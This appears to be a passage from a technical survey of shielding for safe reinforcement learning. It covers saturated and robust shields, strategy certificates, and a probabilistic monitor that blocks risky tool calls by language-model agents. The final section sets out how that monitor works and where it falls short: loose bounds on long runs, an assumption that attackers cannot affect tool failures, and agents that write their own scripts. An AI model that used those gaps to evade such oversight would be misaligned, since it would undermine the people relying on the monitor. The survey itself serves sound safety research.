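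A *saturated* shield is a safe shield that can't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. In the example with two rooms, one saturated shield allows the risky action only in the left room and another only in the right room. A third allows it in both rooms with probability at most 1/2. None of them is best in general, so the designer has to choose where the agent may take the risk.

For the robot, the shield that allows the stairs once, at any visit, is saturated, but it still blocks some safe policies. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at its first visit to D, takes the stairs on its first two trips if it gets heads, and never takes them if it gets tails. It falls with probability ½ · 0.19 = 0.095. The shield still blocks the second trip, because another policy could behave the same way after heads and also take the stairs once after tails, for a total risk of 0.145.

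### Building a shield from data

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one in general. They approximate it from a log of histories and the policy's choices after them. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and extends it:

```
extend(shield, log, threshold):
    for each history h and choice d in the log:
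        larger = shield that also allows d after h,
                 and the choices that led to h
        risk = highest probability of failure under any
               policy that "larger" allows
        if risk <= threshold:
            shield = larger
    return shield
```

The shield stays safe throughout. Its decisions on the logged cases also match those of some saturated shield, so it is not needlessly restrictive on those cases. These decisions depend on the order of the log. In the two-room example, whichever risky action comes first uses the whole budget.

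This is the offline construction. The online one needs no log in advance. It extends the shield after each episode for use in the next, so it blocks a risky choice the first time the policy makes it. Extending the shield during an episode would avoid this delay, but it can make the shield unsafe. A run that enters the left room and a run that enters the right room start from the same shield, and the program would allow the risky action in both, so the agent would fail whichever way the coin landed.

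The threshold applies to each episode separately, so at a threshold of 0.1 an agent may still fail in an average of ten out of every hundred episodes.

The experiments used a slippery corridor with a pit, a power management task, and two drone delivery tasks. The table shows the results for agents trained only for reward, at a threshold of 20%. Each entry gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed:

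| Task | No shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% | 9.7%, 91% |
| drone, 1,859 states | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| drone, 87,000 states | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

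The classical shield blocked 98% of the corridor agent's choices, although that agent already met the threshold. The δ-shield exceeded the threshold in two tasks, where it blocked nothing. In the larger drone task it stayed below the threshold and allowed more choices than the new shields, but nothing guaranteed this in advance.

The new shields depend on the same histories recurring. For an agent that chose at random in the smaller drone task, they allowed hardly more than the classical shield's 72%, probably because such an agent rarely repeats a history. A memoryless version, which ignores the history, allowed 81%, with a failure probability of 2.7%. But in most tasks it was much more restrictive. On the robot's map it could never allow the stairs, since allowing them once would mean allowing them at every visit.

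In most cases, the offline shield nearly reached its final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps of data. The online shield still answered at least 700 queries per second, compared with over 2,000 for the classical shield.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

All these guarantees assume exact transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each exact probability with a range. The resulting model is a robust MDP, in which an adversary picks the probabilities from these ranges at every step. A policy is safe if it meets the requirement with at least the chosen probability, whatever the adversary picks.

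Their shield stores a violation budget, which is the probability of failure that the agent may still use. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a budget for every state that could come next, subject to two rules:

- Each state's budget must be at least as large as the computed bound on the unavoidable risk from that state.
- The average budget after the step, under the worst probabilities in the ranges, must not exceed the current budget.

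In the two-room example, an agent with a budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse. It can't assign 1 to both, because the average would be 1. The shield therefore allows all three safe policies and excludes the unsafe one. This is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because the agent now gives the shield information about the room it doesn't enter.

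The shield also allows the robot that tosses a coin and takes the stairs twice if it lands heads. The robot assigns a budget of 0.2 to heads and 0 to tails. After a first trip without a fall, a budget of 1/9 remains, which is enough for a second trip with a risk of 0.1.

If the designer knows only that the risk of the stairs lies between 0.08 and 0.12, the shield has to assume 0.12. A risk budget of 0.1 then no longer allows the robot to take the stairs once with certainty. It does allow the robot to take them with probability 5/6 at one visit and never otherwise, since 5/6 × 0.12 = 0.1.

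A program can estimate the ranges from samples. If the robot has made 100 trips on the stairs without a fall, the standard 95% interval for the risk extends to about 3.6%. As in the example with two staircases, the designer must also know which transitions are possible, or a minimum probability for them. The confidence in the guarantee is then the overall confidence in the estimates.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe. They also prove a form of completeness: for every safe policy, the shield allows one with nearly the same expected reward, or at least as much if the computed bounds on unavoidable risk are exact. Both results cover only safety requirements and need a finite model of everything relevant to safety.

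Completeness also requires that, if the shield uses a simplified view of the environment, each sequence of simplified states and actions corresponds to at most one real history. Otherwise, a safe policy could behave differently in situations that the shield can't distinguish, and the shield couldn't confirm that the policy is safe.

With learned ranges, the possible loss of reward also depends on how far the estimates are from the true values. The general formula for this loss can be too loose to use. It includes a bound on how long a run can remain undecided. For ten states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the simplest version of that bound is 10¹¹ steps.

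In practice the loss was much smaller. The experiments covered two versions each of a streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with from 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes too wide for the program to build a shield. The shields it did build met the required probability, and with more samples their reward approached that of a shield built with the exact probabilities. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the requirement at small and moderate sample sizes.

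The proof is a stronger reason to trust the shield than these tests, which are weak evidence for safety by themselves because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes would get through 15 without a failure almost half the time.

### Adding liveness and an opponent

A violation budget can keep the robot out of the pit but can't ensure that it delivers. The *actionable strategy certificates* of Baier and colleagues cover parity conditions in games with both chance and an opponent. They use the earlier split into two requirements. The play must stay in a region I with probability at least λ, and with probability 1 it must either satisfy the parity condition or leave I.

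Each part of the split has its own local rule. The rule for staying in I is that x, the certificate's bound on the risk of leaving, must never rise on average. For the parity condition, the designer computes a strategy template on the part of the game inside I, treating an exit from I as a win. Any strategy that follows both rules reaches the threshold λ, even if it is random or uses infinite memory.

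On the robot's plain map, this combination never allows the stairs. A trip fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise brings the robot back to D, where x is the same as before, so the average of x would rise. If the designer adds a bit to the map that records whether the robot has used the stairs, x can be 0.1 at D before the trip and 0 afterwards. The template also requires that if the robot keeps returning to D, it must keep leaving by the corridor or the long way. The robot can then take the stairs once, whenever it is in a hurry, and still deliver forever with probability at least 0.9.

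The certificate fixes in advance how much risk is allowed in each state, much as a saturated shield does. A certificate that set x to 0 at D before the trip would also be valid, but it would forbid the stairs. Baier and colleagues therefore use linear programming to find a certificate that leaves the agent as much freedom as possible, either overall or in the states where the designer needs it most.

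Their completeness results are limited:

- For every memoryless strategy that stays in I with probability at least λ, there is a certificate that the strategy follows.
- If x is 1 minus the highest achievable probability of winning from each state, every strategy that follows the certificate and the template wins with the highest possible probability from every state.
- Every memoryless strategy that is optimal in this sense follows that certificate, but it may violate the template. Baier and colleagues guarantee only that at least one optimal strategy follows both.

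So a single certificate and template can still exclude many strategies that reach the threshold.

In the case study, a robot on a grid has to avoid puddles, reach a work area, and keep maintaining a machine if a human keeps using it. The initial strategy succeeds with probability at least about 0.86. During the run, simulated sensors report the wear each possible move would cause as a random number between 1 and 10. The robot picks the move with the least wear among those that the certificate and template permit.

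Over 2,000 runs of 1,000 steps, this reduced wear by 40% compared with the initial strategy, at the same guaranteed probability of success. Accepting a lower probability reduced wear further. Some improvement was likely because the initial strategy ignores wear. If the robot could always pick the best of four moves, wear would fall by 49% on average, which suggests the certificate restricted it only moderately.

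For games with 257 to 34,645 states, the construction took between one second and just over a minute. These times exclude finding the initial strategy. For parity conditions, that strategy came from reinforcement learning and may not be optimal. Baier and colleagues list shielding learned policies as future work.

### Language-model agents that call tools

Risk thresholds also appear in work on language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as a terminal or an email program. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that blocks a proposed call before it runs if the probability of breaking a security rule could exceed a threshold. The uncertainty comes from the tools and classifiers. For example, a program that detects personal data sometimes misses it.

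Suppose an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B, and wants to send the combined file to an outside company. A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the outgoing file is sensitive with probability

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 · 0.2 = 0.272.

But these events may not be independent. The redaction may fail only when A is sensitive, which raises A's contribution from 0.09 to 0.1. These failures may also occur only when B is harmless, so the two risks never overlap. The total is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks calls at a risk of 0.3 would let the file through if it assumed independence.

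Computing the worst case exactly takes exponential time in general. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probabilities of single events and pairs of events. The resulting optimisation problem can be solved in polynomial time, and its answer is never below the true worst case.

The evaluation used 197 terminal sessions and 377 agent runs from two public benchmarks. On the terminal sessions, with a threshold of 0.5, the new method blocked every call whose exact worst-case risk was too high, and no others. Simulation that assumed independence blocked only 70% of those calls. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

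These figures measure how closely the method matches the exact worst case, not the number of actual leaks. Both benchmarks used randomly generated probabilities, and the tests left out the larger cases because the exact calculation was too slow.

The worst-case bound also becomes less useful as runs get longer. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the bound on the chance that the result is sensitive is 100%, compared with 63% if the files are independent. Information about how the events are related can tighten the bound, but someone has to supply it. Someone also has to describe how each tool passes on sensitive data, which is difficult when an agent writes and runs its own scripts. The guarantee assumes that an attacker can't influence how often the tools fail.

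This method enforces rules by monitoring and doesn't solve an infinite game. The monitor evaluates the proposed call and the calls before it, but doesn't compute which calls could make a later violation unavoidable. This is enough to enforce a rule against leaks as long as the agent can always refrain from sending. It would not be enough if stopping could cause harm, as when an agent is halfway through moving a database. The monitor also couldn't make an agent finish its task, because an agent that never calls a tool breaks none of these rules.
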